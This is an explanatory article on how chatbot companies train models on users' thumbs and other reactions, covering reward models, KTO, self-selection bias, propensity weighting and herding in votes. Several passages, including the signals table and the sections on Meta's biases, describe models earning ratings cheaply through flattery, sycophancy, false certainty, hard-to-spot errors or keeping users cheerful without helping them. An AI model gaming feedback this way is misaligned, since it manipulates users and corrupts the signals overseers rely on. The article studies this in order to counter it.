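# Training AI models on public user ratings: what goes wrong and which ways of combining ratings resist it

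## How a tap on a button becomes training data

Most chatbots let people react to an answer, usually with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the companies behind them can use those reactions to train the next version of the model. The model is the large neural network that writes the answers. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, and repeats. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make some answers more probable and others less. A *user rating* is a reaction an ordinary user gives to an answer during normal use. An *annotator* is someone the company pays to judge answers under written guidelines. Annotators have traditionally supplied most of the human judgement in training.

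Training AI models on public ratings is harder than it sounds. People rate rarely, and often they can't check what they are rating. Some follow the crowd, some cheat, and the honest ones disagree. A better *aggregation rule*, the procedure that combines many people's ratings into one score, can fix some of these problems. The rest are in the ratings themselves, and no aggregation rule can remove them. Following a single tap as it becomes training data helps tell the two kinds of problem apart.

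### From the tap to the new model

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, likes the answer and taps the thumbs-up. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation if the user has rated a response in it, even if they have opted out of training.

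Engineers then turn the stored record into a row of data with three parts: the conversation so far (x), the answer (y), and a label (s), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. They must also decide how to label answers that users didn't rate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The thumbs-up label is 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, so an answer that a user liked but didn't rate gets the same label as one the user hated.

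The rows go into a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict how people would rate an answer. For yes/no labels it outputs a probability p that this answer, in this conversation, gets a thumbs-up. It computes p by passing a raw score u(x, y) through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss:

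loss = −[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)], where p = σ(u(x, y))

If the reward model gave the wine-stain answer a 90% chance of a thumbs-up and the user tapped thumbs-up, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If the label was 0 instead, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and the correction to the reward model is much larger. Over many rows, the loss is lowest when p matches the actual share of 1s among answers of that kind. The pipeline therefore takes a plain average over whoever happens to be in the data, even if nobody has chosen that way of combining ratings.

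Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict ratings mostly because almost every answer has none. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested training with and without a reward model. They had 94,428 thumbs from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta ran on a public website. Training a small version of the bot directly on those thumbs brought no significant gain. When they first trained a reward model on the thumbs and used it to label the bot's other messages too, the share of new replies that scored as good rose from 83.3% to 89.5%. A reward model did that scoring, so the size of the increase is somewhat suspect. A separate measure, overlap with replies that lab members had written, rose only from 16.5 to 16.8.

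The reward model is used mainly in *reinforcement learning*, which means training a model by scoring its attempts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop: the model gets a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. This loop repeats many times.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simple example. Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. In the simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which equals p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when acceptance is more than 25% likely,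 a threshold that follows from the rewards and doesn't have to be programmed in. With the real, more complicated reward, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor could skip the reward model because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and users accept or reject suggestions at once. A chatbot company can't show people every trial answer and wait for a rating, so the reward model supplies the score.

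Before the new model replaces the old one, the company usually runs an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different model versions and compares their behaviour. Nie and colleagues typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, and after a week compared how often people engaged and how much those who engaged did. OpenAI also looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its A/B tests. Ratings can thus be used twice, first to train the model and then to judge whether the training worked. The test can miss a bias that affects both uses, as seems to have happened with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

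### One answer or two

A thumb judges a single answer. Annotators more often see several answers to the same prompt and say which is better. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The usual way to learn from pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

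P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the reward model's score, and training minimises −log P for whichever answer the annotator picked. Only the difference between scores matters, so A should win 73% of the time whether A and B score 2 and 1 or 12 and 11.

When a judge compares two answers, only the difference between their scores counts, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, such as an easy question, a generous judge or a good mood. With thumbs ratings, these effects remain. The thumbs-up for the wine-stain answer may mean that the answer was excellent, that stain questions tend to please people, or that this user gives everything a thumbs-up, and the label is 1 in all three cases.

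Comparing two answers doesn't show whether either is good, since the better of two terrible answers still wins. A more practical problem is that people normally see only one answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the free feedback companies get generally consists of thumbs up or down, without a second answer to the same prompt, so the standard method for training on pairs doesn't directly apply.

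One way round this is KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains the chatbot on single yes/no ratings and needs no separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses against some reference point. KTO keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. For each rated answer it computes r, the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is now than under the frozen copy. It also estimates a reference point z, which is roughly how far the model has drifted from the copy on answers in general. Each rated answer then has a value, and training pushes the values up:

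liked answer: a · σ(β(r − z))
disliked answer: b · σ(β(z − r))

The weights a and b set how much likes and dislikes count, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. Training makes liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable, with both changes measured against the reference point z, which tracks the model's general drift. If the model raises the probability of a liked answer in a way that shifts everything else too, z rises along with r and the value doesn't increase. To increase it, the model has to learn what was particular to the answers people liked.

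Because σ flattens out at both ends, an answer with an extreme r hardly changes the model. This helps when somebody hit the wrong button, but hurts when the answer was difficult and the rating was right. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge both effects. They also show that when people disagree about the same two answers, and likes and dislikes carry equal weight, the KTO update favours the majority's choice. The training method therefore has its own built-in rule for combining ratings.

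On models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after 90% of the liked answers were discarded and the rest were weighted about 13 times as heavily. In another test, keeping only one answer per prompt cut the data by 72%, and KTO won 63% of comparisons against reference answers to DPO's 60%, though the error margins overlap. The data in these experiments came from existing collections of preferences that had been split into single answers. The results therefore show that KTO can use ratings in the format of a thumbs-up, but not whether the public's ratings are good enough to train on.

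### Users and annotators

Users can supply far more ratings than hired contractors, and the company doesn't pay them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and the dataset for its reward model covered 33,000 prompts. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, users gave a thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of turns. At that rate, ChatGPT would get about 15 million ratings a day. The rate for ChatGPT could easily be quite different, but even if this estimate is a hundred times too high, one day would bring in more ratings than the InstructGPT dataset had prompts.

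Knowledge cuts both ways. Users know what they meant. An annotator has only the prompt to go on, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concedes that the annotator's reading of it may diverge from what the user wanted. Then again, people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which puts them in a poor position to notice a confident mistake. OpenAI's contractors had passed a screening test, had detailed instructions for each task and could put questions to the researchers in a chat room. A user has a button. One person presses it because the answer was correct, another because it was funny, a third to say thanks. (Annotators are hardly an oracle either: with all that help, OpenAI's agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.)

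Users also have more at stake in the answer than annotators do. Someone who asks how to clean a jumper has to live with the result, while the annotator moves on to the next task. Xu and colleagues accept that users may care more than paid workers, but add that they may not care enough to give useful feedback, and that some set out to make trouble.

Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on user ratings and on annotators' labels, then tested how well each version told good messages from bad. The model trained on 94,428 user thumbs was 80.7% accurate, while the one trained on 22,928 annotator labels, about a quarter as many, reached 88.8%. The test favoured the annotators somewhat, because other annotators' unanimous verdicts served as the right answers. Still, the gap suggests that volume alone doesn't make up for noise. Adding the user ratings, after some cleaning, to the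 annotators' labels raised accuracy slightly, to 89.2%.

Meta's more recent practice supports the same conclusion. Nie and colleagues had millions of users' reactions available but still made annotators' preferences the main reward, because the user signals stayed noisy despite extensive filtering. They used two of the signals they tried, the predicted chances that the user gives a thumbs-up and that the user continues the conversation, and only to select training examples.

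Price isn't the only argument for user ratings. Williams and colleagues, who are mostly worried about the practice, grant that it fits companies' commercial interests and could give each person better-suited answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that the product is supposed to serve its users, whereas annotators' guidelines encode what researchers think people want. On this view, a model trained on the judgments of 40 contractors misses some of what users want. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also found that real conversations were more diverse than those in two standard annotated datasets. That supports training on users' conversations, but a company can do that and still have annotators do the judging, which is more or less what Meta did with its characters.

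### From BlenderBot to daily updates

The idea predates ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues describe a "self-feeding chatbot" from 2019 that learned from users' typed replies whether they liked its messages. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3 online to adults in the United States, saying it aimed to learn from them. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) specified that the model would be retrained in large batches, never live. Its successor, BlenderBot 3x, followed in June 2023 and was trained on users' conversations, their thumbs ratings and annotators' labels. Evaluators judged 94.4% of its responses good, compared with 85.3% for the original. By 2025 the practice had reached mass-market products. OpenAI added thumbs ratings to ChatGPT's reward signals that spring, and in July Han and colleagues reported training a Meta model on heart reactions. Updates have since become more frequent. In September 2025 Cursor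 needed one and a half to two hours to release a new version of its Tab model to users and collect the data for the next step. By 2026 it was doing something similar with Composer, a much more capable coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports new versions as often as every five hours.

Whatever the pace, a company that trains on ratings faces the same decisions. It chooses which reactions to record and corrects for the fact that only some users respond. It has to keep raters from copying one another, stop organised groups and fake accounts from passing as many independent users, and check that well-rated answers are actually good. Then it must combine the ratings of people who disagree, perhaps by counting only the approval that opposed groups share. During training, it sets how much weight ratings get relative to other goals and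 tries to stop the model from exploiting the users who are easiest to sway. Finally, it decides whether to release the result.

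## Choosing what to record and correcting for who responds

Besides giving a thumbs-up, users may tap a heart, keep chatting, ask for a new answer, complain in their next message, or undo an edit the model made to their code. A company can record any of these actions, but some users take them far more often than others. If the people who respond differ from the people who don't, the data have a *self-selection* bias, which can be large enough to make the worse of two models look better.

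### What the different signals are worth

Ratings are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that users of Cider Chat, Google's coding assistant, rated 0.6% of turns, and that these came from only 2% of conversations. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs feedback. Heart reactions are rarer still, at around 0.1% in Han and colleagues' work at Meta.

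People react much more often in their next message. *Reading Between the Lines* used a language model to classify the sentiment of follow-up messages and found praise or displeasure in about 8% of turns. The labels matched human judgment 75% of the time overall, 85% on negative messages and 69% on positive ones. The classifier often labeled pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step that looked only at what the programmer had written.

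The most common signal is that the user continues the conversation. In the same logs, users replied to roughly 83% of answers. But conversations with unhappy users were the longest, at about 10 turns, compared with 6 for happy users and 4 for neutral ones. A programmer who sends another message may well be asking for the same fix a third time, whereas in Meta's character chats, where people talk for fun, continuing is a better sign. Nie and colleagues counted users as continuing if they wrote back within 10 minutes.

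Edits are also common, since users of a code editor accept or reject suggestions as part of their work. Unlike people giving a thumbs-up, these users have a selfish reason to choose carefully.

All of these signals can also rise without any improvement in the answers:

| Signal | What else it can mean | How a model could earn it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Thanks, amusement, a habit of rating everything | Flattery, a warm sign-off |
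| User continues the chat | The answer failed and the user is trying again | Ending on a question, leaving the job half done |
| User doesn't regenerate the answer | The user gave up | Sounding certain |
| User doesn't complain in writing | The user hasn't noticed the mistake | Making mistakes that are hard to spot |
| User keeps the edit | Nobody has found the bug yet | Suggesting only small, safe edits |

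Companies could also record behavior that people don't intend as feedback. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, by webcam, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. A reward model given only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Most of the improvement came from mouse movement, partly because people have to scroll through long answers to read them. When the researchers trained eight small models on predicted preferences, an AI judge's scores for them rose by an average of 0.35 with mouse data and 0.12 with text alone.

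That result depends on showing people two answers. When the researchers tried to predict the score a worker would give to a single answer, which is all a chatbot user normally sees, the same signals explained only about 5% of the variation. (The workers had also agreed to the webcam. Ordinary users might feel differently.)

### Four biases in Meta's signals

Nie and colleagues found four biases that made Meta's predictions of who would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation unsafe as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The predictions had looked promising because they correlated highly with the scores of the main, annotator-trained reward model and rose from one version of the chatbot to the next.

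Users gave clarifying questions too little credit, because they tended to save the thumbs-up for the concrete answer that came later. If a model asks about the budget before planning a holiday, the question gets a 0 and the itinerary gets a 1, even though the itinerary is good because of the question. A model trained on these labels learns to guess what the user wants and write at length, and Meta's models for predicting thumbs ratings did score wordy answers above clarifying questions.

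Users typically gave their thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, around the time people say thank you and good night. The reward model can't easily separate approval of the help from approval of the goodbye, so it rewards both and gives friendly endings too much credit. Training a chatbot with this reward model makes it more flattering. Nie and colleagues compare this to the *sycophancy* OpenAI found in ChatGPT, meaning flattery or agreement where the facts or the user's interests call for something else.

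The balance of positive and negative reactions also varied widely with what people were doing, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings quite well from the type of conversation alone. A score based on conversation type is little help in choosing between two replies to the same image request. If romantic conversations get more thumbs-up, the model may even score a reply that starts flirting above one that provides the image.

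Finally, the reward models gave too much weight to the user's earlier mood. A dull answer in a cheerful conversation could outscore a skilful repair in an angry one. When training compares several answers to the same message, the earlier mood is the same for all of them, so it cannot help rank them. But if training covers whole conversations, the model being trained may learn to keep people cheerful from the start, whether or not it is helping them.

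These biases arise even when users rate honestly, because the pipeline attaches their reactions to the wrong thing. Comparing answers within the same type of use, or preferably within the same conversation, removes much of the last two biases. The first two are harder to correct because the company has to decide which answer earned the thumbs-up. It could divide the credit among all the answers that led up to the rating, but it would have to guess how much each one deserves.

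### How silence can reverse a result

Self-selection affected ratings in online shops long before it affected ratings of chatbots. In 2005, 78% of book ratings on Amazon were four or five stars, and products typically had many fives, some ones and little in between. When researchers had every participant in an experiment rate the same music CD, the ratings had a single peak. Only 3% of participants gave it five stars, and the average was significantly lower than on Amazon.

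Two kinds of selection explain the difference. People mostly buy things they expect to like, and buyers with lukewarm opinions rarely write reviews. Similarly, people who find a chatbot useless stop using it, and users have little reason to rate an answer that is merely adequate. The pattern also extends beyond Amazon. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2019) examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that how extreme a platform's ratings were depended on how selectively its customers reviewed.

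The direction of the bias varies. Shoppers mostly leave praise, but in Google's coding assistant negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, probably because complaining to a chatbot gets users a better answer and praise does not.

The mix of raters can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 and found a substantial rise in signs that users were vulnerable. They couldn't tell whether people had become more vulnerable or more willing to talk about it, or whether different people had started rating. For instance, as Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may rate to complain about them, so conversations rated for other reasons make up a larger share of the total. A company that compares this year's thumbs-up and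 thumbs-down ratings with last year's likewise can't tell whether a difference comes from a change in who rated.

A made-up example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a company tries two answer styles, each on 100,000 uses. Style A always gives a finished-looking answer and a friendly goodbye. Style B asks a question first when the request is vague. Style B satisfies more people, but its satisfied users are less likely to tap anything:

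| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 1,200 (2% of them) | 350 (0.5% of them) |
| Dissatisfied users | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 400 (1% of them) | 300 (1% of them) |
| Observed approval | 1,200 / 1,600 = 75% | 350 / 650 = 54% |

B is 10 points better, but A wins easily on thumbs ratings. More data won't help, because ten times as many uses would give the same two percentages with more confidence. Labelling every unrated answer 0, as Meta's thumbs-up model does, makes the comparison worse, because A then scores 1.2% and B 0.35%.

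It helps to think in odds, the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one. If satisfied users respond at rate a and dissatisfied users at rate b, then:

observed odds = true odds × (a / b)

This gives 1.5 × 2 = 3, or 75%, for style A and 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.17, or 54%, for style B. If a/b were the same for both styles, the approval figures would be wrong but the better style would still come first. The order flips once A's ratio is more than about 1.56 times B's (2.33 / 1.5), and in this example it is four times B's.

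The formula also suggests a cure. Divide each count by the response rate behind it, and the missing people come back:

A: 1,200 / 0.02 = 60,000 satisfied and 400 / 0.01 = 40,000 dissatisfied, so 60%
B: 350 / 0.005 = 70,000 satisfied and 300 / 0.01 = 30,000 dissatisfied, so 70%

Statisticians call this *inverse propensity weighting*. The propensity is the chance that a person responds, and each response counts as one divided by that chance. A thumbs-up for style A stands for 50 satisfied users, and one for style B stands for 200.

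The company doesn't know the response rates. To find out how often satisfied users tap, it would need to know how many users were satisfied, which is what it is trying to measure. For style B, its logs contain 350 thumbs-up, 300 thumbs-down and 99,350 silences. These numbers fit 70% satisfaction if 0.5% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users respond, but they fit 35% satisfaction just as well if those rates are 1% and 0.46%. Collecting more of the same kind of data can't show which explanation is right. *Bilateral Self-unbiased Learning from Biased Implicit Feedback* (2022), which deals with recommender systems, likewise calls estimating the propensity the critical issue. Its own method estimates the propensity from the recommender's output, which is convenient but somewhat circular.

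### Finding out about the silent users

The most reliable way to learn about people who don't respond is to pick some of them at random and ask. If the company asks 1,000 users of each style whether the answer helped, and all of them reply, each estimate will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the truth. Those 2,000 replies would be enough to show that B is better, even though the voluntary ratings from 200,000 uses ranked the two styles in the wrong order.

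Some people will ignore the question. Suppose 80% of A's satisfied users reply, compared with 60% of everyone else. By the formula above, A's approval is then 67% instead of 60%, while B's stays at 70%. B still ranks above A, as it should, but the gap is too small. Asking helps because it raises all the response rates, and when most people in each group respond, the rates can't differ by a factor of four.

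The company does have to choose the moment by chance. If it asks only when a chat has ended pleasantly, it will recreate the bias towards friendly endings. It should also ask sparingly, since Chang and colleagues cite evidence that frequent requests for ratings can make users less satisfied. Asking 1,000 users out of 100,000 would mean bothering one in a hundred. (X also solicits ratings, though as a defence against manipulation.)

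A random sample can also make the voluntary ratings more useful. Once the company knows that about 70% of B's users, or 70,000 people, are satisfied, it can calculate that 350 thumbs-up is a response rate of 0.5% and use that rate to weight later ratings. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied this approach to search engines, where position on the page affects what people click. It used a small randomised experiment to estimate the effect of position, then learned from ordinary clicks weighted to correct for it. A chatbot company would need to measure response rates again whenever the model's style or the rating button changed, because either could alter who responds.

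A cheaper remedy is to balance the data by type of use. If people generating images rate ten times as often as people asking for medical information, their ratings will dominate training unless the company corrects for it. The company can calculate approval separately for each type of use, then weight the results by each type's share of actual traffic. Nie and colleagues similarly sampled training conversations so that the users' purposes, languages and conversation lengths matched either real traffic or a chosen target. They also reserved at least 10% of the sample for opening exchanges and took no more than 3% from any single character.

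Their experience shows how easily a sample can become skewed. To find difficult prompts, they first tried selecting those with the lowest average reward scores. But long conversations generally got lower scores, so role-play and romance were four times over-represented. They switched to prompts where the scores of several answers varied most, which compares answers to the same prompt with one another.

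Balancing only fixes differences between the groups the company separates. If styles A and B were both used to answer cooking questions, balancing by type of use would not change the reversal.

The most ambitious remedy is to model the chance of responding along with the preference itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, do this with actions such as copying an answer. They assume that a user copies an answer only if two things are true: the user likes it, and the user is in the habit of copying that sort of answer. Their system estimates the probability of each, p for liking and t for acting. If the user doesn't copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is:

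p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For an answer with p = 0.7, the chance that a silent user liked it is still about 70% if people almost never copy answers of that kind (t = 0.02), but falls to 19% if they nearly always copy the good ones (t = 0.9). Silence is therefore evidence against a factual answer that people would normally paste into a document, but means almost nothing in casual conversation. The system uses these chances as labels, updates both estimates, and repeats.

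Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which they knew the true preferences and simulated who would respond. Their reward model explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in those preferences, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a model that treated silence as dislike. A standard form of inverse propensity weighting, which also counted silence as dislike, explained 6%, 15% and 59%, so it did worse on the first dataset than making no correction.

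These are big improvements, but they come from simulated users, who are easier to correct for than real ones. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct, and the copying data reveal only the product of p and t. An answer that 70% of people like and 2% of those copy looks the same as one that 35% like and 4% of those copy. Telling them apart requires something else, such as a random sample or an assumption about how people behave. The researchers also varied the share of satisfied users who respond from 10% to 90%, while the rate of thumbs in the chatbot figures above is closer to 1%. The method's advantage was greatest at the low end of that range, which is encouraging, but it may not hold at 1%.

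Weighting also magnifies accidental ratings, however accurately the weights are estimated. If each thumbs-up for style B stands for 200 people, 100 people tapping the wrong button would add 20,000 satisfied users who don't exist.

### What written complaints add

A written complaint often explains what was wrong with an answer, which even a perfectly weighted thumbs-down can't do, so it should be more useful for training. The evidence looked disappointing at first. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback in two large collections of real conversations. They tested whether a model improves more when it learns from the content of a complaint as well as from whether the reaction was positive or negative. The content helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on the longer and more complex questions in WildBench. They concluded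 that such feedback is a noisy learning signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that much of the problem lies in how researchers measure the improvement. They took good answers to difficult questions and had a model plant one error in each, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Then they asked two models to improve the damaged answers, with different amounts of simulated user feedback. The share of errors repaired was:

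| Feedback given | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. It helped, but a full correction helped about three times as much. Feedback from real conversations also seemed useful, raising the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

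Yet when an AI judge compared the larger model's answers to the questions with planted errors, it preferred those written without feedback, by 38% to 27% with the rest tied. Even when the feedback had led to a repair and the other answer still contained the error, the judge picked the repaired answer just 55% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is because a model that can't find an error on its own also has trouble noticing that someone has fixed it. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's answers correctly 88% of the time when it could repair the error unaided, and 72% when it had needed feedback.

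This could explain why earlier work found so little benefit, since Liu and colleagues also used a model to compare the answers. The evidence is strong for the planted errors, where the researchers knew what was wrong. It is weaker for real conversations, because the automatic check of whether an answer had solved the problem agreed with human annotators only slightly more than chance would predict. The experiments also revised individual answers and didn't train a new model on the feedback, so it is still unknown whether training would preserve the benefit.

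Written feedback is noisy even with a good judge, because many complaints reflect one person's preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model check whether each real complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% passed. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, that is useful to know about that person. But a company that trains on the complaint without checking it will teach its model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

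## Keeping raters from copying one another

A random sample of users gives a fair picture only if each reply is the person's own judgement. *Herding* is when raters move towards ratings they have already seen. If a forum shows 40 upvotes beside an answer, the next reader may upvote it partly because others did.

Agreement can also have other causes. A thousand people can laugh at the same joke because they share a taste or the joke is good, or a group may have agreed in advance how to vote, which is brigading. Hiding the earlier ratings makes it possible to distinguish herding from both, because it stops the copying, while people with a shared taste still agree and an organised group can still coordinate elsewhere.

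### How two early guesses can outweigh everyone after them

Economists call the extreme case an *information cascade*, and the usual classroom example is an urn with three balls. The urn is equally likely to hold two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red. One at a time, people draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce which colour they think is in the majority. They hear all the earlier guesses but never see anyone else's ball.

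Suppose the first two people each draw blue and guess blue, and the third draws red. Each blue ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly blue, and each red ball halves them, so two blues and a red leave the odds at 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of blue. The third person therefore sensibly guesses blue despite drawing red. The fourth person knows that the third would have guessed blue whatever the draw, so the third guess adds no information. This leaves the fourth person, and everyone afterwards, in the same position as the third.

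If the urn is mostly red, the chance that the first two people both draw blue is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, according to lecture slides from Jackson State University (2015). Everyone after them then guesses wrong, however many people take part. If the first two guesses differ, they cancel out and the third person starts afresh. According to notes from the University of Toronto, the chance that no cascade has started after k pairs of people is (4/9)^k, which is under 2% after ten people. Allowing for these fresh starts, one group in five ends up stuck on the wrong colour. If 101 people instead wrote down their colours in secret, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

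A cascade is also easy to overturn. Even after a thousand guesses of blue, the public evidence still amounts to two blue balls, so two people showing red ones would balance it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews thirty years of research and describes how learning from others can stop completely and how the mass behaviour it produces is fragile.

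Real raters probably copy one another less than the people at the urn, who were trying to guess the colour of a ball. Someone who dislikes a joke can say so no matter how many others laughed. Experiments are needed to measure how much raters do copy.

### What one fake vote does

Ordinary voting records can't show whether raters copy one another, because a comment with a high score that goes on to collect more upvotes may simply be good. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor avoided this problem in an experiment published in *Science* in 2013 by assigning the first votes at random. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, they followed 101,281 comments over five months on a news site much like Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. They gave 4,049 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left the rest alone.

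The fake upvote made the next vote 32% more likely to be positive, and those comments ended with scores 25% higher than the untouched ones. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but MIT News reports that other readers' corrective upvotes outweighed these.

The fake vote might have changed people's opinions or just changed who voted. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that it drew in different types of voter, but that the share of upvotes changed within groups of the same users. So at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

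The 25% figure probably doesn't apply to every rating system. The comments received 308,515 later ratings, only about three each, so one fake vote was a large part of what most readers saw. The effect also depended on the topic, with upvotes leading to more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun".

A larger experiment on Reddit itself gave a different pattern. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on 61,794 posts and 67,534 comments and left about 60,000 others alone for comparison. They checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes:

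| | Effect of a random upvote | Effect of a random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Comments | No clear effect | −37.4% |

In the Reddit experiment, readers didn't correct the downvotes, which lowered comments' final scores. One likely reason is that Reddit sorts by score, while the site in the earlier experiment sorted by time. On Reddit a downvote pushes a comment down the page, where fewer people see it, so the results combine the effects of copying and visibility. The scores were also so uneven that a few very high ones dominated the averages, and whether upvoted comments did better depended on the statistical test. Both experiments show that a single early vote can change the final score, but the votes that mattered differed between them.

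Small early differences can also lead similar groups of people to favor different things. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults. Visitors could listen to, rate and download songs. A fifth of them saw only the names of bands and songs. The rest were split at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

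Seeing download counts affected which songs succeeded and by how much. The gap between hits and flops was wider in all eight worlds than in the independent group, who saw no counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group, which differed only by chance. Both effects grew in a second run, where the researchers replaced a randomly arranged grid with a list sorted by downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

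The counts may have worked mainly by steering people towards certain songs. The median visitor listened to only one song, and people could not download a song they hadn't tried. The experiment is therefore better evidence about popularity than about whether people's tastes changed. *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking partway through. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though not for the market as a whole.

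### Where copying can enter AI training

Private thumbs ratings in a chatbot have an advantage over public votes because raters don't copy one another. Users don't see how many others liked an answer, and the answer was usually written for them alone.

But companies also train on public votes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, turned upvotes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, into pairs of better and worse answers for training reward models. Stack Exchange answers got a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one if the asker had accepted the answer. The logarithm happens to reduce the effect of voters copying one another. If copying adds 25% to the votes of a popular answer, the score before rounding rises by only 0.32, so the rounded score stays the same about two times in three.

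The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 385,000 labelled pairs of Reddit comments, accounts for when comments were posted. One comment counts as better than another only if it came later and still got a higher score. Otherwise older comments would win just because they had more time to collect votes. This rule removes cases where the first comment gets ahead and stays there, but a later comment can also owe its success to a lucky first upvote. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the dataset for both training and testing.

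*VPO* (2024) uses the number of votes to measure how strongly people prefer one comment to another. This makes sense if the votes are independent, but if they aren't, a big lead may only mean that the comment got ahead early, and the model learns to treat that chance lead as a strong preference.

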